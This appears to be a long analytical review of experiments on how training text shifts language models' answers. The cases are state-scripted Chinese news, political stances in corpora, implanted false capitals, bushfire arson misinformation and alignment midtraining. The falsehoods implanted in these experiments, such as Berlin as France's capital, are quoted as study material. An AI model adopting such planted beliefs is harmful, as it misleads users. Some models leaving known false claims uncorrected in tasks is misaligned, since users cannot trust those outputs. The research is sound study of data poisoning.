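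The test had 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answer with the original model's and picked the answer that reflected more positively on the subject.

The plotted doses count training examples of at most 512 tokens each, although they are usually described as documents. The 64,000 examples came from 41,517 articles, so some articles must have been split or repeated. The first dose of 6,400 examples therefore contained at most 3.3 million tokens, perhaps from far fewer than 6,400 separate articles. That upper limit is within the 1 to 5 million tokens at which models usually began to accept a false claim in the experiments with synthetic documents.

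### The dose curve

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Training on unscripted news or general web text also raised the rate above 50%, but by less.

The curve does not show the minimum amount of text needed to change the model's answers, because the researchers saved the first copy of the model only after 6,400 examples. By then the win rate had already risen from 50%, which means no difference, to about 80%, and most of that rise could have happened in the first few updates. Finding the minimum would require copies saved much earlier, for example after 64, 320 and 1,600 examples. The top of the curve is also hard to interpret, because the win rate cannot exceed 100% even if the answers keep getting more favourable.

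The figure of 80% also overstates the effect of scripting, because part of the rise comes from training on any Chinese text. The unscripted articles are the matched control, so the effect of scripting is the gap between the scripted and unscripted curves. Suppose unscripted news had produced a win rate of 65%. Scripting would then account for 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 25 points if the two win rates are treated as independent. A judge could measure this gap more directly by comparing the scripted model's answers with the unscripted model's, but the researchers compared each model's answers with those of the original model.

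Subject matter may still explain part of that gap. The matching used broad topics, such as "local politics" or "business and finance", so the scripted articles could have mentioned national leaders more often than their matches did.

It is less clear why general web text made the answers more favourable. Chinese web pages may be more favourable to China than the mostly English text that Llama 2 was trained on before. Removing pages that copied scripted wording would not have removed every page that censorship or official media had influenced. Llama 2 may also have become better at Chinese, and the judge may have preferred fluent answers, but this is unlikely to be the main reason because answers about five other countries changed much less.

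### How precise the win rate is, and what it leaves out

For a win rate of 80% on 144 questions, the usual calculation gives:

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20/144) = 0.033

95% interval = 80% ± 1.96 × 3.3 points, or about 73% to 87%

This treats the questions as independent, but they come from only 19 templates. One template asks whether China is an autocracy, an autocratic country, an autocratic regime and about ten similar things. Nine others each ask the same question about five leaders. In the extreme case where all questions from a template got the same verdict, the 144 questions would count as only about 15 independent ones, and the lower end of the interval would fall to roughly 60%. That is still above 50%, but the estimate would be much less precise.

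The published intervals also cover only variation between questions, not between training runs with different seeds. Seed variation matters more for the gap between scripted and unscripted news than for the overall rise, because the gap is smaller.

A win rate also leaves out how much more favourable each answer is. The researchers published examples from the largest dose that show more than a slight change of tone:

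| Further training | Is China an autocracy? | Are local elections in China fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power lies with the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |
| Unscripted news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but the government may influence results |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct severely |

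On the first question, training on scripted news changed the model's answer from yes to no. On the second, the model trained on general web text answered about as positively as the one trained on scripted news, and it wrongly described China's electoral system as multi-party. Two questions are too few to tell how common either pattern is.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate individually whether each answer reflected positively on its subject. Training on scripted news raised the share of positive answers more than training on either of the other two sets. This shows that some answers changed from not positive to positive, which a head-to-head comparison cannot establish. The ratings still do not measure whether the answers would change readers' views of China.

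### Other languages and other training recipes

Training on scripted news in Chinese also changed answers to the same questions in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. Traditional Chinese also shares the most tokens with the simplified Chinese training text, followed by Japanese and then Korean, and Waight and colleagues suggest that shared tokens help the effect spread. Traditional Chinese is a weak test of that idea because it is the same written language in different characters. English answers also became more favourable, but less so than Chinese ones.

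False claims from English synthetic documents, by contrast, affected answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as strongly as in English. This may be because Llama models are trained mainly on English text, so what they learn in English may transfer to other languages more easily than what they learn in Chinese. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different models and different kinds of claim.

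The main result held when the researchers reduced the LoRA rank from 32 to 8, and when they repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, scripted news again made answers about China more favourable, and the effect again spread to other languages.

Post-training made more of a difference. When the researchers translated the 6,706 instructions into Chinese, the gap between the original and trained models shrank for all three sets of text. The main experiment therefore probably shows a larger effect than a developer would see after post-training a model in Chinese. Commercial post-training is also far longer and often deals with political questions directly.

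The scripted news also came late in training, just before the short post-training, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this timing probably increased its influence. They present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training.

### Scripted text in a real training corpus

The experiment's relevance depends on how much of this text developers' training data contains, so Waight and colleagues searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web pages. They compared five-word sequences in each document with those in scripted articles and in articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an official app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They counted a document as a match if its similarity score was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two assistants read samples of pairs that scored just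 above this threshold and attributed the overlap to copying in 86% and 95% of cases.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24% for documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, and was highest for those that mentioned plenums, the full meetings of the party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

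The researchers note that state-coordinated text makes up 41 times as much of the corpus as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it counts state-coordinated text copied anywhere on the web but Wikipedia text only on its own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state-coordinated text was 12 times as common.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The rest of the matching text had spread elsewhere, so counting only the outlets' own pages would miss most of the influence. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages by outlet in a different corpus, FineWeb-2. State media supplied only 0.2% of its Chinese pages, but the share was much larger in languages with little text online, reaching 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur.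 These figures count editorially independent public broadcasters as state media, and only about 60% of the state media pages in those two languages came from outlets under state control.

CulturaX contains 3.1 million matches, nearly 500 times the number of documents in the training experiment's first dose. But most of them share only some passages with scripted text, and the corpus contains about 60 other Chinese documents for each match. If only documents on the same question dilute the effect, the relevant share for a question about plenums is closer to 24% than to the 1.64% for all Chinese documents.

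### Signs of influence in commercial models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text and gave five commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases closely enough to count as memorised, which was at least the rate for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. In *Memorization Evidence*, an online update that includes models from 2026, newer and larger models had higher rates. The models were therefore probably trained on such text, but memorised phrases do not show that their answers reflect its point of view.

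The next test compared answers in Chinese and English. If Chinese training text has the most influence on answers in Chinese, a model's answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government when the question is in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated into the same language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a language model judged answers to a similar set of questions, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for answers from Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for answers from Claude 3 Opus. Results were similar for questions written by real users.

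These models are now old, but *Model Audit*, another update, found a gap in the same direction in all nine newer models it covers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had the smallest language gap, at 59%. Its English answers already described China's political system in the government's own terms, so its Chinese answers had little room to be more favourable, and the small gap doesn't make it the most neutral of the nine. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models' answers in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were the most favourable to China in both languages.

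The 75% for GPT-3.5 compares its answers in two languages, while the almost 80% for the trained Llama model compares answers in one language before and after training. The figures measure different things, so neither can be used to estimate the other.

The language gap has other possible causes. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, whatever the government does, and a company's post-training may work differently in the two languages. To test the first explanation, Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Answers in the local language were more favourable to those in power in countries with less press freedom. In countries with the freest press, they were about as favourable as answers in English, or slightly less so. Good Authority, a politics website,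 reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in an audit of 38 countries. If national pride alone explained the gap, it should be similar everywhere.

This makes national pride a less convincing explanation, but the evidence is still correlational. Countries with a free press differ from others in many ways, including wealth and the amount of independent writing online. The researchers acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that the influence of state media best explains all six together. They name two main limits. Their measure captures only some of the ways the Chinese state shapes text, so it probably understates how common state-influenced text is. And nobody has a commercial model trained without any such text to serve as a control.

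The audits are therefore further evidence that the predicted pattern exists in products that have been through full post-training. They don't show how much of the text is needed to produce it, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of it each model was trained on.

### Political stances in training data and in models

If documents shape political answers, a model's views should resemble those in its training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested this with three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew large random samples from each training set and had a language model classify the documents' positions on eight issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, they calculated:

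stance of the data = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing documents)

The models repeatedly answered 239 statements from European voting guides, presented in many wordings. The correlation between the stances in the data and those in the models' answers averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

The correlations are high, but each is based on only eight points, one per issue. The 95% interval for Falcon 2 ran from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which often gave invalid answers, it ran from −0.09 to 0.93, so that result is compatible with no relationship. Five of the seven comparisons also came from versions of the same model, Olmo 3.

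A more basic difficulty is that the training sets' stances were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the pretraining sets. A model trained on one would therefore match the others almost as well. Showing that models follow their own data would require training sets that disagree, as in the scripted-news experiment. Ceron and colleagues describe the relationship as an association and say it does not establish that changing the data would change the model's stance by a proportional amount.

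Their counts do help show how much existing text a new set of political documents would have to compete with. In the sample from Olmo 3's main pretraining set, which left out code and mathematics, about 3.8% of documents leaned left and 2.2% leaned right. If half of the 5.9 trillion training tokens were the kind of text sampled, and political documents were of average length, the model would have trained on about 180 billion tokens of text with a political leaning. The first dose of scripted news, at 3.3 million tokens, would be about one part in 50,000 of that. A dose that changes Llama 2's answers about China when the model is trained on it last, and by itself, might not visibly shift a model's broad left–right position if a developer mixed it into pretraining.

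### Training on opinions, and on sports teams

Finetuning can shift political answers with much less text. *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?* (Blumenthal, 2024) describes early work by Kai Chen, Kristina Lerman and colleagues on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. As few as 100 partisan examples changed the models' answers, even on topics the examples did not cover, and GPT-3.5 was easier to shift than Llama 2 7B. The examples showed the models how to answer, which is more direct than training on documents.

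More recent work suggests that such shifts weaken with distance from the training topic. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their answers moved most on direct political questions and less on questions further from the training data, although the training still affected results on a test for gender bias. Other models were trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. These documents changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but not answers to loosely related ones or the models' behaviour in practical tasks.

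All 144 questions behind the scripted-news result were directly about China's leaders, institutions or political system. The 80% win rate therefore does not show that the model would also write a more favourable summary of a trade dispute or give different advice to someone planning to invest in China.

A small experiment with sports teams shows how easily training can change a model's political answers for reasons unrelated to what the text means. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite team, one on 98 examples with teams from coastal US states and the other on 99 with teams from the American South. Every example paired the same question with a team as the answer. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern one more conservative.

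He then asked both models to rate their support for nine things, such as abortion, immigration and the Republican Party, on a scale from 0 to 9. He read the probabilities of the five most likely answers instead of sampling answers. The original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. The trained models spread their probability much more widely, sometimes around a different number. Both often rated their support for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement at 0, where the original gave 5.

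The two models did not change as predicted. They gave similar answers to most questions, and neither moved clearly to the left or the right. Both became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one.

Part of the change may be a loss of coherence. When Terry asked the models to explain their more extreme ratings, some explanations contradicted the number, and others were nonsense. The coastal model's explanation for one rating on abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The southern model sometimes gave a rating of 1 for its support for gay marriage, followed by a statement that it had meant 9. Terry also raises the possibility that the training taught the models to state opinions at all. The original model's usual response is that it has no opinions, while every training example stated a preference.

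The southern and coastal models serve as matched controls for each other. Their politics changed in much the same way, so the choice of region probably had little to do with it. Comparing the southern model only with the original would have made its support for southern teams seem to be the cause. With nine questions and one run of each model, the experiment could still have missed a small difference between the two. A third model, trained to name a favourite colour, would help to show whether the sports teams mattered at all.

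## False capitals and bushfire posts: answers compared with decisions

The experiments on political answers did not test whether a changed answer leads to a changed decision. A model that names the wrong capital of France when asked might still use the right one when it plans a trip. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) gave an early reason to expect such gaps. It found that prominent methods for editing single facts directly in a model's weights often failed to update related facts that should have changed too. In October 2026, Tian and Rizoiu looked for a similar gap in models that had learned false statements from training text.

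### A guessing game with eight cities

Eight models received further training on short statements about countries and their capitals, including 1,000 extra statements for each country being tested. One copy of each model got false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Another copy got true statements in the same places, with the same sentence templates, schedule and training seed, so the named city was the only planned difference.

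The models then played a game that never appeared in the training text. A board holds eight cities: the true capital, the false one and six others. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", without seeing the whole board. A fixed rule turns the answers into a choice of city. In this invented board for France, each row gives the answers that would be right if that city were the capital.

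| City | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Madrid | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Oslo | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lima | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cairo | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tokyo | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
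| Rome | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The rule picks the city whose row is closest to the model's answers. Any two rows differ in four places, so a single wrong answer never changes the choice. Paris and Berlin differ on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. If the model follows Berlin on three of these and is otherwise correct, the rule picks Berlin. If it follows Berlin only on questions 1 and 2, its answers are equally close to Paris, Berlin and Cairo, and the rule breaks the tie using the model's confidence in each answer. A partly learned falsehood about Berlin can therefore lead the rule to pick Cairo, which is unrelated to the falsehood.

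To get each answer, Tian and Rizoiu compared the model's probabilities for "true" and "false":

lean(group) = log p("true") − log p("false")

The answer is yes if the lean for the four named cities is at least as large as the lean for the other four. Comparing the two groups cancels out any general tendency the model has to agree.

The direct test gave the model the start of a sentence about a country's capital and checked whether the true or the false city had the higher average log probability per token. The table shows averages over five training seeds, with the result for truthful training first in each pair.

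| Model | False city wins direct test | False choices in game | Rise (points) | Correct choices in game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 14.4 | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 4.0 | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 3.1 | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 4.4 | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 1.7 | 95.8% → 88.4% |
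| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 10.3 | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 2.4 | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 3.8 | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models answered 95.8% to 100% of the direct questions with the false capital, yet false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Some of the smaller rises are uncertain. In Qwen3.5-9B, the rate of false choices after false training had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across seeds, more than the rise itself. But the rate rose in all eight models.

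#### Where the effect weakens

Much of the gap seems to come from the form of the question rather than the step from answer to decision. The smallest model favored the false city in 100% of direct comparisons and in 94.5% of comparisons among all eight cities. The rate dropped sharply on yes-or-no questions. When a single question separated the true capital from the false one, the model's answer favored the false capital on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models. This rise of 14 to 16 points is about the same as the 14.4-point rise in final choices. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the rise was about 7 points on single questions and 4 in the game.

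Asking for a choice instead of an answer therefore removed little of the effect in one model and perhaps half in the other. Each training sentence stated one country's capital, so a test that asks the model to finish such a sentence is much closer to the training text than a question about a list of four cities.

A model may use a false fact more readily after writing it down. Tian and Rizoiu asked three models trained on false capitals a total of 231 questions about the currency or continent of a country's capital. The models gave 63 answers that fitted the false city when they had to name the capital first, but only one when they gave just the final answer. One model named Berlin as the capital of Chile and then gave its currency as the euro, but answered "Chilean peso" when asked for the currency alone. A model can give a country's currency without working out its capital, so the short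 answers do not prove that the false fact was inactive. Still, the result suggests that assistants that write out their reasoning could be more affected than the game implies.

#### Subtracting ordinary disagreement

Two truthfully trained models also disagree on some boards. To allow for this, Tian and Rizoiu trained a second truthful copy of each of the two smallest models with a different seed. If A and B are the truthful copies and P is the falsely trained one, then:

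excess = T(A, P) − ½ × [T(A, B) + T(B, A)]

T(X, Y) is the share of boards on which the choice changes in a given way, such as from true to false, between model X and model Y. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model switched from the true to the false capital on 63 of 825 boards, or 7.6%. The truthful copies disagreed in this way on about 1.2% of boards, so the excess was 6.4 percentage points.

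The adjustment is rough because A and P share a seed and B has a different one, so the subtracted disagreement includes seed effects that the first term may lack. Starting from B instead of A gave an excess of 5.3 points.

The same formula can measure the excess of switches from the true capital to an unrelated city. At 1,000 statements, this excess was 11.0 points in the smallest model, compared with 8.9 points for switches to the false capital. Mixed answers like Paris–Berlin–Cairo explain at least part of this. The model's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separated the two capitals, but rose slightly on questions that put both on the same side.

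Gemma's correct choices, by contrast, fell by 26.4 points, while its false choices rose by only 10.3. In a separate run with 128 statements per fact, its accuracy fell by 13 points on one kind of question and 19 points on the other. The training probably damaged its ability to answer such questions at all.

### Facts that still passed the direct test

At 500 statements per country, the true capital still won the direct test in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three runs) for each of the two smallest models. An auditor relying on that test would have found no problem with these facts, but they accounted for 26 of the 63 true-to-false switches in the smaller model and 12 of the 18 in the larger. For the same facts, truthful copies switched on only about 3 boards in the smaller model and 1.5 in the larger.

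In the smallest model, the facts that passed and the facts that failed had shifted by almost the same amount, which the verdict alone does not show. For the facts that passed, the log-probability margin of the false city over the true one moved from −18.4 to −0.15 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token. Per token, the true city went from about 100 million times as probable as the false one to 1.16 times as probable. For the facts that failed, the margin moved from −16.4 to +0.30, which made the false city more probable per token than the true one.

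The excess of true-to-false switches was also similar, at 6.1 points for facts that passed and 6.6 for facts that failed. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −6.5 to +5.0, so whether a fact passed might still be related to decisions, but the experiment found no such relationship.

The dose probably explains why the verdict was so uninformative. The training text kept 465 true statements about each country, so at a dose of 500 false statements the two cities appeared almost equally often. The formula from the section on triggers, n/(n + m), gives the false city 52% at that dose, so a small difference decides which city wins. In a related test on the smallest model, the average preference for the false city was 0.174 at the lowest dose, 100 statements, where the formula gives 0.177. At 1,000 statements it was 0.613, where the formula gives 0.683. The preference grew gradually with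 the number of false statements, but the false city's share of wins in the direct test jumped from 54.5% at 500 to 100% at 1,000.

A margin is therefore a better audit than a pass-or-fail result, but it does not predict decisions well either. Across runs and settings, the rank correlation between a country's margin and its excess of false choices ranged from −0.63 to +0.77. Each correlation used only 11 countries, so wide variation is unsurprising.

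Free answers can also contradict the direct test. In a smaller study of Llama-3.1-8B, the true city had the higher score in 10 of the 17 cases where the model stated a false capital, so a higher score does not rule out a false answer. None of the three models tested stated the true capital when the false city had the higher score.

### Losses that truthful training also causes

As described earlier, training Qwen3.5-9B on true statements about capitals lowered its score on the MMLU knowledge test nearly as much as training it on false ones. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the comparison with documents that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model trained on these documents scored 8.0 points below the original but only 0.2 below the model trained on true ones.

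The benchmark also failed to detect the false fact. Only six of its 14,042 questions mention the spleen, and two of those are about its location. The model trained on the false fact answered both correctly, although it preferred the false answer on all 12 questions written to test this.

Even a single matched control can mislead. Across three training seeds for the capital documents, the original and two more, the differences between false and truthful training were −0.31, −0.35 and +10.4 points. The last figure is large because the truthful run in that pair dropped to 61% accuracy, compared with 73% in the first pair, not because falsehoods helped.

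In the Llama study with 128 statements per fact, the truthfully trained model answered all 12 questions about capitals correctly, but the training had left it unable to choose between two groups of cities by writing "A" or "B". It repeated a passage of text on all 768 of these prompts. The falsely trained model gave invalid replies on 648. Without the truthfully trained model for comparison, readers would probably have blamed the false statements for those invalid replies.

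### The bushfire posts

False claims about capitals are artificial, so Tian and Rizoiu also used a claim that had circulated on Facebook. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021), police had taken legal action, ranging from cautions to criminal charges, against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Many of the others had allegedly broken a fire ban or dropped a lit cigarette or match.

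The posts contain two errors, an inflated count and a false description of what police did. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on 256,000 tokens of text that included 100 passages from the posts, which made up 4,500 tokens, or 1.76% of the total. (Their main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendices identify it as Qwen2.5-1.5B.) In two control conditions, they replaced the passages with either corrected versions of the posts or neutral text. They trained models with three random seeds in each condition and gave each model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

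Models trained on the bushfire posts said that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Ten of the 12 requests did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 claims came in answers to those ten.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. The three runs produced 5, 2 and 8 assertions out of 12, while no control run produced more than 1. With only three runs, the average of 42% is a poor predictor of the result of a fourth.

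In one run, the model was trained on only 25 passages, about 1,100 tokens, and asserted in 6 of 12 answers that people had been arrested for arson. In the matching run with 100 passages, it asserted this in 5 answers. Few experiments described so far used so little text, but a single run cannot establish that 25 passages are enough. The 25 passages made up 0.44% of a very short training run, and the test asked about exactly the event they described.

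#### The count and the wording

Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that changed the count and the wording separately, to find out which part of the posts taught the arson story. In each condition, three models each answered four questions.

| Count in passages | Wording in passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving exactly 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
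| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The arrest wording led models to assert arrests, and including the count led them to state the number, with almost no overlap between the two effects. The same models showed this pattern on the 12 earlier questions. They asserted arrests in 14 and 16 of 36 answers after the arrest wording and in none after the other wording. The number was less common there, appearing in 4 of 36 answers in each condition that used it.

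The arrest wording also replaced the correct description in the models' answers. Models trained on the arrest wording never said that people had been charged, while models trained on the charges wording said so in 6 to 8 of 12 answers. Even training on the corrected posts did not make the models reliable, as they often gave the right description with the wrong number, such as 14 people charged instead of 24.

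#### What outlived the false number

In the answers to the original posts, only 7 of the 15 assertions of the story gave the false figure of 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of those assertions.

Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models directly how many people police had charged, and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true count of 24 exceeds neither, so a reply above either threshold gave a wrong decision for that threshold. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. Fifteen of the 22 early replies of 183 became 133, which still exceeds both thresholds. Wrong threshold decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96.

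That rise was mostly drift unrelated to the posts. Wrong decisions also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68 of 96, often because those models began to answer 133 without having read the posts. The gap between the two conditions narrowed from 23 decisions to 18. Models trained on the posts still ended with more wrong decisions than either control (the corrected posts ended at 48 of 96).

### What truthful training repaired

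Tian and Rizoiu also tested two remedies for the false capitals. The first, further training on text that did not mention the affected countries, did not remove the false answers. In one study with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 121 of 165 answers began with a false city before this training, and 146 did afterwards. Llama and Gemma, too, still produced false statements after training on more than half a million tokens of unrelated text. Facts in the OLMo experiment faded over billions of tokens, so these runs may have been too short to show the same decline.

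The second remedy, training on the true statements, worked well on direct questions. In a study where false statements had replaced all the true ones, corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. But they chose it on only 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Models that had never read the false statements chose correctly on 88.4% of boards after the same extra training.

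To separate the effect of the true statements from that of extra training in general, they calculated:

effect = (corrected − replayed, after false training) − (corrected − replayed, after truthful training)

Each term is the percentage of correct choices in the game, and "replayed" means an equal amount of training without the affected countries. The three runs gave −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points.

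Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the factual answer but not the decisions built on it. But before the correction, the falsely trained models still chose the true capital on 81% to 94% of boards, which suggests that the correction broke decisions that were mostly right. Afterwards, the models chose the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards and answered "true" about half the time whatever the question, so they had apparently lost the ability to play the game. Nobody has explained why this happened only to models with a history of false training.

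The finding also comes from one of nine planned combinations of model and type of fact. Six failed a screening test before any false training began. In the other two, some of the truthfully trained models lost the ability to play after correction, so they could not serve as controls.

When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they would on the web, correction did much less harm. The models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, and correct choices in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. They scored higher than the truthfully trained models in some runs and lower in others. The corrected models still kept some trace of the falsehood. When the researchers instructed them to use the false capital, they chose it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for models that had never learned it.

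Putting correct information in the prompt is an easier remedy. When the prompt explained the difference between the police categories, none of 12 answers from the models trained on the bushfire posts claimed arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong count. People respond similarly to corrections of the same story. *Black Summer arson* (2025) found that a misleading article blaming the fires on arson changed how Australian and Canadian participants reasoned about fires, and that corrections largely reduced its influence.

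### How far the results carry

Most of the models in the game have 9 billion weights or fewer, and the largest uses only 3 billion of its 48 billion at a time. More capable models may connect answers and decisions more closely. Smolin and Wilder found that in the best models they tested, a single stated probability captured over 90% of the information in all the model's other responses about its next decision, but much less in weak models. They studied judgements about patients, games and experiments, not implanted facts.

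Larger models' answers and actions can also differ, even without training on false documents. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine writing task. Of the claims each model had corrected when shown them alone, it left between 19% and 90% uncorrected in the task, and GPT-5.1 had the highest rate. The tasks also discouraged unrequested comments, so part of this is the models following instructions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent in a simple grid world sometimes reported correctly that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

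Training on more text does not guarantee that a model will act on a claim either. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-weight model on about 56,000 documents. The model then passed tests of belief in the documents' message, but after later training it did not act on that message.

In the capitals game, Tian and Rizoiu give the full training recipe for the two smallest models. With 1,000 false statements per country, those statements made up about 35% of the training tokens, and training made three passes through the data. That is a large share but a small amount of text for each country, because each statement had only 8 to 20 tokens. A set of 1,000 contains no more text than 16 to 40 of the synthetic documents used to teach false claims.

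The statements also came from only five sentence templates. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents made models much better at applying a claim to indirect questions, and their models often used implanted claims in practical tasks. Repetitive text may therefore partly explain the weak carry-over from direct answers to the game. Training the same models on 40 varied articles about Berlin as the capital of France would test this with about the same number of tokens.

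## Documents about animal welfare and about how AI behaves

Most experiments so far taught models claims, such as the name of a capital or the right oven temperature. Values are harder to test because they should affect answers about situations that no document mentioned. If a city asks how to clear foxes from a park, a model that values animal welfare should mention the foxes' welfare, even if its training documents were about cats and chickens.

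AI developers want to know whether training documents can change how a model behaves, because they cannot give it examples of good conduct for every situation it will meet. One proposal is alignment midtraining, in which developers train a model, before post-training, on documents about the values it should have. Two experiments from 2026, one with a few thousand documents and the other with several million, seem to have conflicting results on whether the effect lasts.

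### About 2,500 documents on animal welfare

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared two ways of making Llama 3.1 8B Instruct more considerate of animals. They trained one copy on documents such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles, which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote from a template. The documents reported invented findings in which attention to welfare led to better results, but did not tell the reader to care about animals. They often added that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The researchers trained the other copy on questions and answers in which an assistant gave compassionate replies.

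The test, called ANIMA, has 26 questions. In one, a marine biologist asks whether to collect dozens of newly discovered deep-sea creatures. In another, a farmer asks how to schedule the spraying of cornfields, without mentioning animals. A judge model passes or fails each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, and the score is the average. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for the model trained on questions and answers.

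The paper is not entirely clear about how many documents produced the 76.8% result. The abstract gives 3,000, the methods section describes 2,500, of which 2,200 were for training, and the results section gives about 2,500 for each model. Other experiments in the paper used different numbers of documents.

| Comparison | Documents per model | Starting model | ANIMA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal documents or questions and answers | About 2,500 | Instruct | 76.8% or 40.4% |
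| Documents on animals or on urban density, then 5,000 unrelated examples | 2,700 | Instruct | 55.7% or 44.8% |
| Animal documents that do or do not mention AI | 5,400 | Base | Higher with AI |
| Animal documents by Gemini, Claude or Grok | 1,000 | Base | 46.7%, 38.4% or 37.3% |
| No further training | 0 | Base | 10.2% |

The untrained score in the last row is for the base model, the version before post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh give no score for the untrained Instruct model, which was the starting point for the main comparison. The base model is a poor substitute because it answers all kinds of questions poorly. Training it on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples that contained little about animals raised its score to between 17% and 20%.

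Without the right starting score, we can't tell how much of the 36-point gap came from the documents raising the score and how much from the questions and answers lowering it. The questions and answers may well have lowered it, because the replies in that training set averaged only 74 tokens, and a model that has learned to answer briefly has less room to satisfy several criteria at once.

### Tokens, questions and the judge

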